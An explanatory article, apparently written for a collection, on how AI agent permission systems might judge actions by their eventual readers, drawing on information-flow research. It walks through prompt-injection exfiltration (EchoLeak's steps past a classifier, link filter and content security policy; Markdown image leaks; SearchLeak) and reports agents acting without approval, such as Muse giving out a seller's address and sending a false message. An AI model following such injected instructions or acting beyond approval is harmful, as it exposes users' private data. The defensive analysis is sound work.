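# Judging the risk of an AI agent's actions by their downstream effects rather than their named recipient

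## What an agent's permission system sees when it approves an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, a file system or a command line. Because its actions have effects outside the conversation, most agents come with a permission system, which is software that allows an action, blocks it or asks a person. Permission systems usually decide by the type of action and its stated target. For example, they check whether the agent may send email at all and whether it may send email to a given address. But information can spread beyond the addressee when people forward it, programs copy and index it, or a web page contacts other servers while it loads. Whether a permission system should account for this spread, and how it could, is an open problem in agent security.

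### The agent loop

Agents use the same language models as chatbots, but they "run in a loop", according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026, in *Fortune*). On each turn, the model reads text that includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any documents or messages the agent has opened so far. The model then proposes a tool call, which is a request to use one tool with particular arguments. The permission system checks the call. If the call passes, the tool runs and its result is added to the text the model reads. The model then proposes another call or gives its answer.

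*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The model only writes out a proposed action, and the non-AI components execute it. The permission system sits between these two steps.

The contents of a tool call are fairly standard. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to tools. Each tool in the protocol has a unique name, an optional plain-language description and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. A call to send an email would include the name of the mail tool, an address, a subject line and the body. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends that the software show the user the inputs before the call goes out, to prevent exfiltration, the movement of private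 data to someone not entitled to it.

### Allow, block or ask

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, lets users write permission rules that allow, deny or ask about a tool or a pattern of commands. For each call, the software looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a company denies every command of a cloud provider's tool, it also denies the harmless command that lists files, even if another rule allows it. Because the software enforces these rules rather than the model, instructions to the model may change what it attempts but not what Claude Code permits.

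When a rule requires approval, the person sees a prompt. If they approve, the action runs and the model receives the result. If they refuse and add a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. Many prompts also include an option to stop asking about similar commands, which turns a single decision into a standing rule.

AI agents commonly ask users to approve actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause for approval while working and 16 let users set boundaries, such as the folders or networks an agent may touch. The details vary considerably between products. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow",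 "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had reviewed the action in the user's place. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, but its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to set permissions for that browser.

Some systems sort tools in advance by how far their effects reach. *SemaClaw* (2026), a proposed design for personal agents, lets "internal" tools such as memory retrieval and workspace management run without approval, on the grounds that they cannot affect anything outside the agent. The user must approve each call to an "external" tool, a category that includes file operations and outgoing requests to other services, and sees the proposed action with its arguments. This avoids many approval prompts.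 The reasoning is sound for each internal tool on its own, but it is weaker when an agent retrieves something private from memory and later passes it to an external tool.

### What the check has before it, and what it lacks

A permission system usually has the tool's name, its arguments and the target stated in those arguments. The target, or **named recipient**, is the person, site, file or page to which the tool call is addressed. For instance, Claude Code's prompt for a command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a line saying that the command requires approval. Wang and colleagues found that the typical production prompt is a raw command on a single line, and that some products show little beyond the question of whether to allow the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)* similarly describes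 permission rules as mostly concerning technical units familiar to developers, such as tools, arguments and resources.

Tools can also carry hints about their own behaviour. The Model Context Protocol defines four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Only the last concerns where data might go. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers (2026) warned that a tool's operator can supply false hints, so software must distrust them unless it trusts the operator. Even an accurate hint describes only one tool in isolation. The risk of a tool that searches email, they wrote, depends on what other tools the agent has.

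The permission check has no information about what happens after an action runs. For example, the arguments of a call that updates a shared web page contain the page's address and the new text. They do not list the people who receive notices about the page, the programs that copy it, or the servers that a visitor's browser contacts when it opens the page. Those facts are in the settings of other software, often run by another organisation, and someone may change them a week after the approval. A **downstream effect** is what other software or people do with an action's result after the action has run. The **eventual readers** are everyone who can obtain the data after the action and its downstream effects, including servers that only log requests. The named recipient may be one of many eventual readers.

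A permission system can lack information about what led to an action as well as what will follow from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has forbidden this transfer, but the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The final call doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't show how the file was made.

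Hossain and colleagues tested how much this matters to the people who answer prompts. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and gave each volunteer twelve requests to judge, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the approval screen displayed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
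| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Arranging those facts around a consequence reduced wrongful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the study does not settle whether the arrangement itself helps. The volunteers came from social media and judged invented tasks, so the exact rates may well differ for people guarding their own data. In the invoice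 example, even the fullest screen showed only that the file would reach the auditor, not what the auditor's own software might do with it afterwards.

Professionals have this difficulty too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners judged agents largely by what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were much less clear about what an agent did with data out of their view.

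Security engineers describe such flows in terms of sources and sinks. A **source** is a point where data enters the agent, such as an inbox, a file or a web page. A **sink** is a point where data can leave it, such as an outgoing email, a web request or an edit to a shared document. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the same terms with a slightly different emphasis, treating a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Both senses often apply to the same thing. An inbox, for example, supplies private data and also lets a stranger leave a message for the agent to find.

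### Prompt injection and the three ingredients of data theft

The stranger's message matters because language models follow instructions but cannot reliably distinguish who gave them. The user's request, the developer's rules and the text of an incoming email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, so the model may carry out an order contained in the email. When an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, this is called **prompt injection**. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

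Early injections could be as simple as a direct command inserted into a Wikipedia article. OpenAI says that models have become better at ignoring these and that effective attacks now look more like the social engineering people face at work. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack written as a polite follow-up about a company restructuring, which succeeded in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI concludes that detecting a well-made injection is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, so designers should also limit what a deceived agent can do.

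Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three things an attacker needs to steal data through a deceived agent: the agent must have access to private data, be exposed to untrusted content, and be able to communicate outward. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the outward channel carries the data to the attacker. If the agent has no access to private data, the attacker may still cause other harm but cannot steal anything confidential.

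The outward channel is the hardest ingredient to recognise, because many tools can send data out even though their names don't suggest it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the agent offers for the user to click. He also lists more than a dozen disclosed cases in well-known products between April 2023 and mid-2025. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which the data left.

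The three ingredients may come from three separate calls, so a permission system that checks each call alone can approve all of them. An agent might read a private file, then open a web page, then send a request to an outside service, and each step may be ordinary on its own. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers in one session, so the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol treat the risk as a property of the whole session.

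### Exposure without an attacker

Private data can also reach the wrong people when nobody is trying to steal it. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the risks of agent systems, gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike". In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reported that Muse agreed a pickup with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message confirming that Robb was there. Robb was not there and did not know about the arrangement. The address was exposed to the named recipient as soon as the message arrived, so a check on the recipient and the contents could in principle have caught it.

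The Information reported that an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply there without approval. An engineer who acted on the reply's faulty advice made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who weren't authorised to see it, for about two hours according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Meta confirmed the incident and said that the data had not left the company and that no user data was mishandled. The named recipient of the agent's action was a forum of colleagues, and the exposure resulted from what a person did after reading the post.

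### A weekly note on a project page

A simpler, invented case helps compare ways of checking an action. An agent at a company writes a weekly note about its team's progress and posts it on the team's project page. The tool call specifies the page as its target and includes the note's text as an argument. The named recipient is the team, which has 8 members.

The page has some features that do not appear in the call. It loads images from servers outside the company, emails every change to one outside contractor, and feeds a search assistant that 400 employees use.

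## The named recipient and the eventual readers in access-control research

Computer security researchers studied the difference between a named recipient and the eventual readers decades before AI agents existed. They distinguish access control from information-flow control. **Access control** limits who may use an object, such as which accounts may open a file. **Information-flow control** limits where the contents may go after that. An office has strict access control but no information-flow control if only the personnel department can open the salary file, while anyone in the department can paste a figure from it into an email.

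Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access-control mechanisms controlled immediate access to objects but not where information could flow afterward. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, similarly objected that a user who lets another read her data cannot control how the other user distributes it. A permission system that checks an agent's tool and the stated address likewise controls only immediate access.

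### Programs that already have access

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on private data. The customer gives the service only the data it needs, and the system blocks access to everything else. The service can still pass the data it received to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the **confinement problem**.

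Lampson listed several ways for the data to escape. The service could remember the data until the service's owner next used it, save the data in a file that the owner could open later, or send the owner a message. It could also encode information in the bill for its work, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it used the machine so that another program could detect a signal in the system's speed. Lampson called the files and other shared storage "storage channels", the bill a "legitimate channel", and system load a "covert channel", meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

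Checking the recipient would not catch most of these leaks, because the owner is the proper recipient of a bill and a saved file may have no reader until days later. The customer is also unlikely to notice a leak, since it generally leaves no sign, whereas a wrong calculation produces bad output that the customer can use as evidence in a complaint. Agents have similar weak points. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tool outputs and logs among the places where an agent can leak personal data.

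Lampson dismissed the simplest solution, forbidding the service to call any other program, as impractical. His more workable rule allows calls but requires the system to also confine any called program that is not trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will not leak the data or help another program leak it. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed that the customer determine everything the service puts into them. He compared this to a purchase order, in which the buyer states the price and the seller may refuse the job. Because closing a covert channel completely might take a lot of computing resources, he also suggested only limiting how much data it could carry.

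Lampson's rule applies to the project page's own software, the program that sends the page's emails and the search assistant. The company has to trust or confine each one. Trusting the search assistant is reasonable only if someone has checked which employees can see its answers.

Lampson's service might be hostile, but Norm Hardy described a program written without malice that still caused damage at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

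In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having permissions from both the user and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file and one supplied by the user for the debugging output.

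The Tymshare accident destroyed data rather than disclosing it, but it is relevant to disclosure because an agent has the user's permissions and may also follow instructions from strangers. Permission to write to an address does not establish that the user wanted this data to go there. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted input on trusted data. However, capabilities don't determine what happens after a proper write. An agent with a capability for the project page could post its note, and the contractor would still get the email.

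### Labels that travel with the data

Denning attached the restriction to the data. In her model, every object, whether a file, a variable or a user, has a label called a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the → relation forbids.

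The most familiar example is the military ranking of unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, in which information may move up but not down. Classes can also be sets of categories. Denning imagined a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only into objects marked "medical", while a combination of medical and financial information may flow only into objects marked with both. In this scheme the ⊕ of two classes is simply their union:

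{medical} ⊕ {financial} = {medical, financial}

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class at least as restrictive as both. The ⊕ operator yields this class, so a combined result is exactly as restricted as its inputs require.

The relation is also transitive: if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Denning assumed this for consistency, since a program could otherwise make a forbidden transfer in two permitted steps. So if each operation is secure, any sequence of them is too. Checking an agent one call at a time can therefore be enough, provided that each check uses the class of the data and the class moves with the data. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues described, the new file would have inherited the restriction on the raw invoice rows, so the attempt to send it to the auditor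 would have failed whatever the file's name.

Transitivity also means that if a company allows drafts to flow to the project page and the page to flow to the contractor, it cannot consistently forbid drafts from flowing to the contractor. By allowing the agent to post drafts to the page, the company accepts every onward flow that the page's settings already allow.

Information can flow without being copied. In one of Denning's examples, a program sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. If *b* starts at some other value, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. She called this an **implicit flow**. An agent could cause one by adding "budget review needed" to its weekly note only when a salary is above a certain amount. Readers would learn something about the salary without seeing a figure, even in weeks when the phrase was missing.

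Denning left covert channels out of her model, so it solves only part of Lampson's problem. Its main contribution to the question of eventual readers is to separate the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts her lattice among the foundations of current work on tracing what agents do.

### Control that stays with the originator

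In the military scheme, a central authority decides what each class may do, but sometimes the source of a document wants to make that decision. Under **originator control**, recipients need the originator's approval before they pass on a document or a new document that contains it. The policy began as a marking on paper documents, defined in a directive from the US Director of Central Intelligence.

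*Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) places originator control between two older policies. Mandatory access control applies uniform rules to everyone. Discretionary access control lets a file's owner decide who may read it, but a recipient who makes a copy can often decide who may read the copy. Originator control keeps restrictions on copies, as mandatory control does, but lets the originator change them for a particular person or document. McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) had proposed a similar policy, owner-retained access control, for US defence and intelligence requirements that neither older policy could meet.

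Under originator control, receiving a document does not give someone the right to choose its next reader. This is hard to enforce because, as Park and Sandhu note, the traditional solutions work only inside a closed domain, where a central authority can check every request. For documents that leave the domain, they proposed encrypted containers that open only in tamper-resistant software, which checks for a licence that the originator has issued or approved. They acknowledged that such software was still hard to make trustworthy on a hostile machine. The company in the project-page example could use originator control to restrict its own search assistant, but it has much less influence over an email that has already reached the contractor.

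### Permitted readers and actual readers

In Myers and Liskov's model, the label on a piece of data lists its owners and, for each owner, the readers that owner accepts. The **effective readers** are those that every owner accepts. In their example, the label is {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}. Owner o1 accepts r1 and r2, and owner o2 accepts r2 and r3, so only r2 may read the data.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. The new label has all the owners from the two original labels. If an owner appears in both, only the readers on both of that owner's lists remain. As a result, the effective readers of the combination are the intersection of the two original sets:

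readers(X combined with Y) = readers(X) ∩ readers(Y)

Suppose the agent's weekly note combines a salary figure with a schedule. Only Ana, Ben and Carla may read the salary figure, but all 8 members of their team may read the schedule. The note may be read only by people allowed to read both, so it has 3 permitted readers.

Ownership determines who can change the set of permitted readers. If Ana owns the salary figure and Dev, the team leader, owns the schedule, the note's label contains a separate list of readers for each of them. Dev could add all 400 employees to his list and the note would still have only 3 permitted readers. If Ana added the rest of the team to hers, it would have 8. Myers and Liskov call adding readers **declassification**, and owners can do it only in their own part of the label.

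Data leaves the system through output channels, which have labels too. In the basic case, a program may write to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data. This rule works only if the channel's label is correct. In Myers and Liskov's example, if several people can read a printer's output, the printer's label has to identify all of them, or data may leak. They therefore leave the creation of channels to trusted code that accounts for the actual devices.

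For the project page, this means comparing the note's permitted readers with everyone the page reaches. The table makes this comparison for the note with both facts and for one with only the schedule. It assumes that the 8 team members are among the 400 employees who use the search assistant and that the contractor is not.

| What has happened | People who can read the note | Unpermitted readers, salary and schedule (3 permitted) | Unpermitted readers, schedule alone (8 permitted) |
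|---|---|---|---|
| The note is on the team's page | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| The page has emailed the contractor | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| The search assistant has indexed the page | 401 | 398 | 393 |

The outside servers that supply the page's images would add further readers if the requests they log contained any of the text.

An ordinary check on the address would approve both notes, because the agent is allowed to write to the page. The note with the salary figure breaks the rule immediately, since 5 members of the team are not allowed to read it. A permission system could catch this if it had the figure's label and the team's membership list, without considering any downstream effect. Every named recipient is allowed to read the schedule, so posting that note is a breach only because of the contractor and the search assistant. It is therefore the better test of whether it is worth looking beyond the named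 recipient.

The schedule's label may also be wrong. Dev may not mind if the whole company sees when his team is busy, in which case blocking the note would be a nuisance. A label's accuracy depends on the person who sets it, and people often want to release part of something confidential. Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study. A trusted program removes identifying details from patients' records, and researchers then analyze what remains with someone else's statistics software. The software can compute with the data but cannot release it, because it is a permitted reader and not an owner. The researchers publish their findings once the study has enough patients that nobody can extract information about an individual.

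In the same model, a program may safely handle data that its user has no right to read, because the labels restrict where the program can write the data. This suits agents, which often need private information to do a job. An agent could use Ana's salary figure to check a budget and then post only the schedule, if the software tracked which parts of the note depended on the figure.

Myers and Liskov acknowledged in a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, that information-flow control had been difficult to put into practice. But Myers argued in *Mostly-static decentralized information flow control* that common alternatives such as access control either prevent applications from sharing data usefully or allow private information to leak.

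### The argument for judging by effect

The case for considering eventual readers has three premises:

1. The harm that the permission system should prevent is exposure, in which someone obtains data they are not entitled to have.
2. Whether exposure happens depends on who the eventual readers are.
3. The named recipient does not determine who the eventual readers are.

A check based only on the named recipient may treat some harmful and harmless actions the same way, so a permission system meant to prevent exposure should also account for the eventual readers.

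The first premise is reasonable for confidentiality but doesn't cover every harm. Tymshare lost its billing records without anyone having to read them, and a permission system needs other checks to prevent that kind of damage.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, although "readers" can mean people who could read the data or people who actually do. Flow control uses the first sense, so it counts all 400 employees, even though most may never search for the team's schedule. Someone estimating the expected harm might reasonably give more weight to the contractor, who receives the text by email, than to an employee who would have to look for it.

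The third premise is a claim about particular systems, and the project page supports it. If the company turned off the contractor's emails and the search index, the same tool call would reach 8 people instead of 401. The premise is weaker for a message that appears on one person's screen and is then deleted, and it becomes stronger as a company connects more software that copies, indexes or forwards text.

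The named recipient still matters, since the recipient is usually the first of the eventual readers and sometimes, as with Matt Robb's address, the one who should not have the data. The argument is that approving the recipient is not enough. The assumption most open to objection is that the permission system can find out who the eventual readers are before the action runs.

### Whether later effects can be foreseen

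One objection is that nobody can predict what other people and programs will do with information, so judging permissions by their effects is guesswork. A well-known theorem from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) appears to support this. The paper models access control as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as the right to read a file. Commands change the table when certain conditions hold. For example, a file's owner may give someone else the right to read it.

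They then asked whether a right could leak, meaning whether any sequence of commands from a given set could change a starting table so that the right appears in a cell that did not have it before. Since an owner can always give rights away, they suggested removing the owner and other trusted parties from the table before asking.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. They showed how to build a protection system that simulates any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. The rights in the table represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and one particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can determine for every protection system whether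 a right will leak. There is even a single protection system for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

The answer changes if the system is more restricted:

- If each command makes only one elementary change to the table, an algorithm can decide the question. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, so it probably takes exponential time. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in part of that proof and corrected it.
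- If no command can create new users or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which again probably means exponential time.
- Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.
- Removing the ability to delete things is not enough. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, lists the question as undecidable for monotonic systems, in which rights can only accumulate.

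Later researchers looked for models that were both useful and possible to analyse. *Implementation Considerations for the Typed Access Matrix Model in a Distributed Environment* (Sandhu and Suri, 1992) works with a model in which each user and object has a type. This model combines strong safety properties with the expressive power of the 1976 model, and the paper shows that even a simplified version can express originator control.

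The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people may still be able to analyse a particular company's systems. Harrison and colleagues compared it to the result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. They wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases.

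The theorem also covers only access rights, and a file's contents can be exposed without anyone gaining a right to the file. Ana has the right to read the salary figure. If she copies it to the project page, 5 colleagues can see it even though nobody has gained a right to the original file. A proof that no right can leak would therefore not show that only the 3 permitted readers can see the figure.

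A flow check does not have to predict exactly what will happen, because it can refuse any flow that it cannot show to be safe, although this means refusing some harmless ones. Denning knew of the undecidability result and looked for restrictions that would make security simple to decide. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) describes a procedure that can prove, before a program runs, that its supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. An agent is harder to certify in advance because the model chooses each step as it goes, but software can still check the labels at each step.

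Some later effects can be found without prediction. The contractor's email subscription and the search assistant's index are both settings that already exist when the agent makes its call, though they may be difficult to look up. If someone adds a new subscriber next week, the original check could not have accounted for that, but the page's software could check again before sending the email if the note still had its label. If a team member tells a friend about the schedule over dinner, no permission system could have prevented it. The company has to trust its employees with such things, much as Lampson's customer has to trust some programs.

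So the objection is correct about some effects, but it does not justify ignoring those that current settings already make certain or likely. When a permission system can't determine who reads a destination, the cautious choice is to treat it as public and send only public data there. That could block a lot of ordinary work. For example, if the project page's settings were unknown, the agent could not post even the schedule without someone's approval.

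### Whether the flow suits its setting

Reader sets specify who may have the data, but not why some people are entitled to it and others are not. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy addresses this. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that information should be gathered and shared in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Nissenbaum (2007) cited the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of such norms.

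The recipient is only one of five parameters the theory uses to describe a flow of information. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* list the others as the subject of the information, the sender, the attributes (the type of information) and the transmission principles (the terms on which it moves, such as "in confidence"). A flow has contextual integrity if it conforms to the established norms of its setting.

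This can give a different answer from a reader set. Suppose Carla may read the salary figure because she runs the payroll, and she also sits on the promotions panel. Any message that sends her the figure goes to a permitted reader, but using it to decide a promotion might break the norms under which she received it. Myers and Liskov's model could represent part of this difference, because it can treat a person's roles as separate readers. A flow can also fit the theory when a list would block it. If the contractor's job is to arrange deliveries around the team's schedule, most people would expect the contractor to see the schedule, even if Dev never added the contractor to the list.

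Contextual integrity better explains what "entitled" means in the argument's first premise, but it is harder to automate. Software can look up a page's subscribers, whereas an office's norms exist largely in people's habits and expectations. Colleagues may disagree about those norms, or have none yet for something as new as a search assistant that reads project pages.

The theory also has difficulty with data that escape its norms because they seem meaningless on their own. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of bare GPS coordinates. Combined with a name and a time of night, they may reveal where someone lives. Denning's model can restrict such combinations. Her example is a database that controls names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. The restriction works only if someone has labeled the coordinates before an agent combines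 them with the name.

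## Exposure when the agent's output is displayed

When software displays an agent's answer, it can contact other servers and expose information to the people who run them. This can happen even when the answer's named recipient is the user, who is usually entitled to the information. The permission system may never check the answer, because an answer is not a tool call.

### How an image can carry text out

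A model's answer is plain text, often written in Markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and images. **Rendering** turns that text into what a screen shows. The text contains only an image's address, so the browser has to request the image from the server at that address. Browsers do this automatically, because having to approve every image would make web pages tedious to read.

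A web address can contain text beyond the names of a server and a file. Websites routinely add such text, for instance to specify the size of a picture or record which newsletter a visitor came from. The server receives the whole address and usually logs it. If a prompt injection leads a model to write an image address that includes a line from the user's email, the server's owner can read that line in the log, even if the server never sends back a picture.

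Most images don't expose private data in this way. When someone opens the project page in the earlier example, the browser might request a logo from an outside server. The request is the same every week, so the server's owner can learn that someone opened the page but not what the note said. The risk comes from addresses that the agent writes, because those can vary with the private data it has read.

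Willison calls the technique Markdown exfiltration, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes it as well known and includes it in a set of tests for agents. Microsoft gives the example of a malicious email that makes an AI system search for messages about password resets and send out their contents by fetching an image. The image can also appear outside a chat window. *Takedown* (2025) describes a coding agent whose built-in diagram tool could load a picture from an outside server without asking the user.

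### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats that they can already open. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The data took the following path:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email that contained instructions. The employee did not have to click on anything in it.
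2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot searched for relevant material and gave the model the outsider's email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It chose sensitive information from the material it had been reading and put it in the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser requested the image as it displayed the answer. A Microsoft service passed the request to the outsider's server, which logged the address.

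The employee was Copilot's only named recipient and was entitled to everything in the answer. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. It could not expose files Copilot had not retrieved, but an employee's question about a confidential project would lead Copilot to retrieve the documents an outsider might want.

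Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a more privileged one to reach protected resources. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted instructions make a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

One of Microsoft's defences was a classifier trained to detect prompt injections in incoming content. The researchers addressed the email's instructions to the employee without mentioning an AI system, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia notes that good training data for such classifiers is scarce because an injection can have almost any subject, tone or language. Requests to gather information are also common in office email, so a stricter classifier would probably block some legitimate messages.

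Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers before displaying them, but the filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The researchers first got Copilot to display a link that the employee would have to click. They then replaced it with an image, which the browser would request without a click.

The next obstacle was the page's content security policy, an **allow-list** of servers from which a browser may load images and other material. An allow-list names the destinations or commands that software may use without asking. The policy stopped the browser from contacting the researchers' server directly, but it permitted many Microsoft domains, and some services on those domains would fetch an outside address on request. One SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such requirement,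 so the researchers used it. The policy worked as designed, but it applied only to the first server the request reached.

Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email. But the email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left out the citation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

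Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral also assessed which defences should stop such an attack. They expected that separating outside content from trusted content would make the model less likely to follow the email but would not, on its own, stop data from leaving, whereas strict limits on the browser's requests would. They based this assessment on public documents and did not reproduce the attack. They also recommended allowing requests only to a product's own servers, but Microsoft's servers include the Teams service that passed the request on, so this restriction would help only if it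 also excluded services like that one.

### Two scores for the same leak

GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of exploitation | 3.9 | 3.9 |
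| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data) | Low | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Overall score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

"Scope" refers to whether a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. If the scope is unchanged, the overall score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place. If it has changed, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08:

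NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 = 9.288, which rounds up to 9.3

A change of scope also raises the impact figure. That change alone would have raised NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the low integrity rating accounts for the remaining 0.7 of the gap between NVD's score and Microsoft's. Most of the gap therefore comes from their disagreement over whether the leak crossed a security boundary. They agreed on the ease of the attack and the severity of the confidentiality loss.

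### SearchLeak and relays

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company Varonis, showed that data could leave Copilot by a similar path, through the feature that searches an organisation's emails, calendars and files. The attacker sent the victim a search link to Microsoft's own website. Such a link normally contains the words to search for, and Copilot followed those words as instructions, as if the user had typed them. After one click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image, with the title of an email in the image's address. Even a title can be sensitive, since it may include a security code for logging in to another service.

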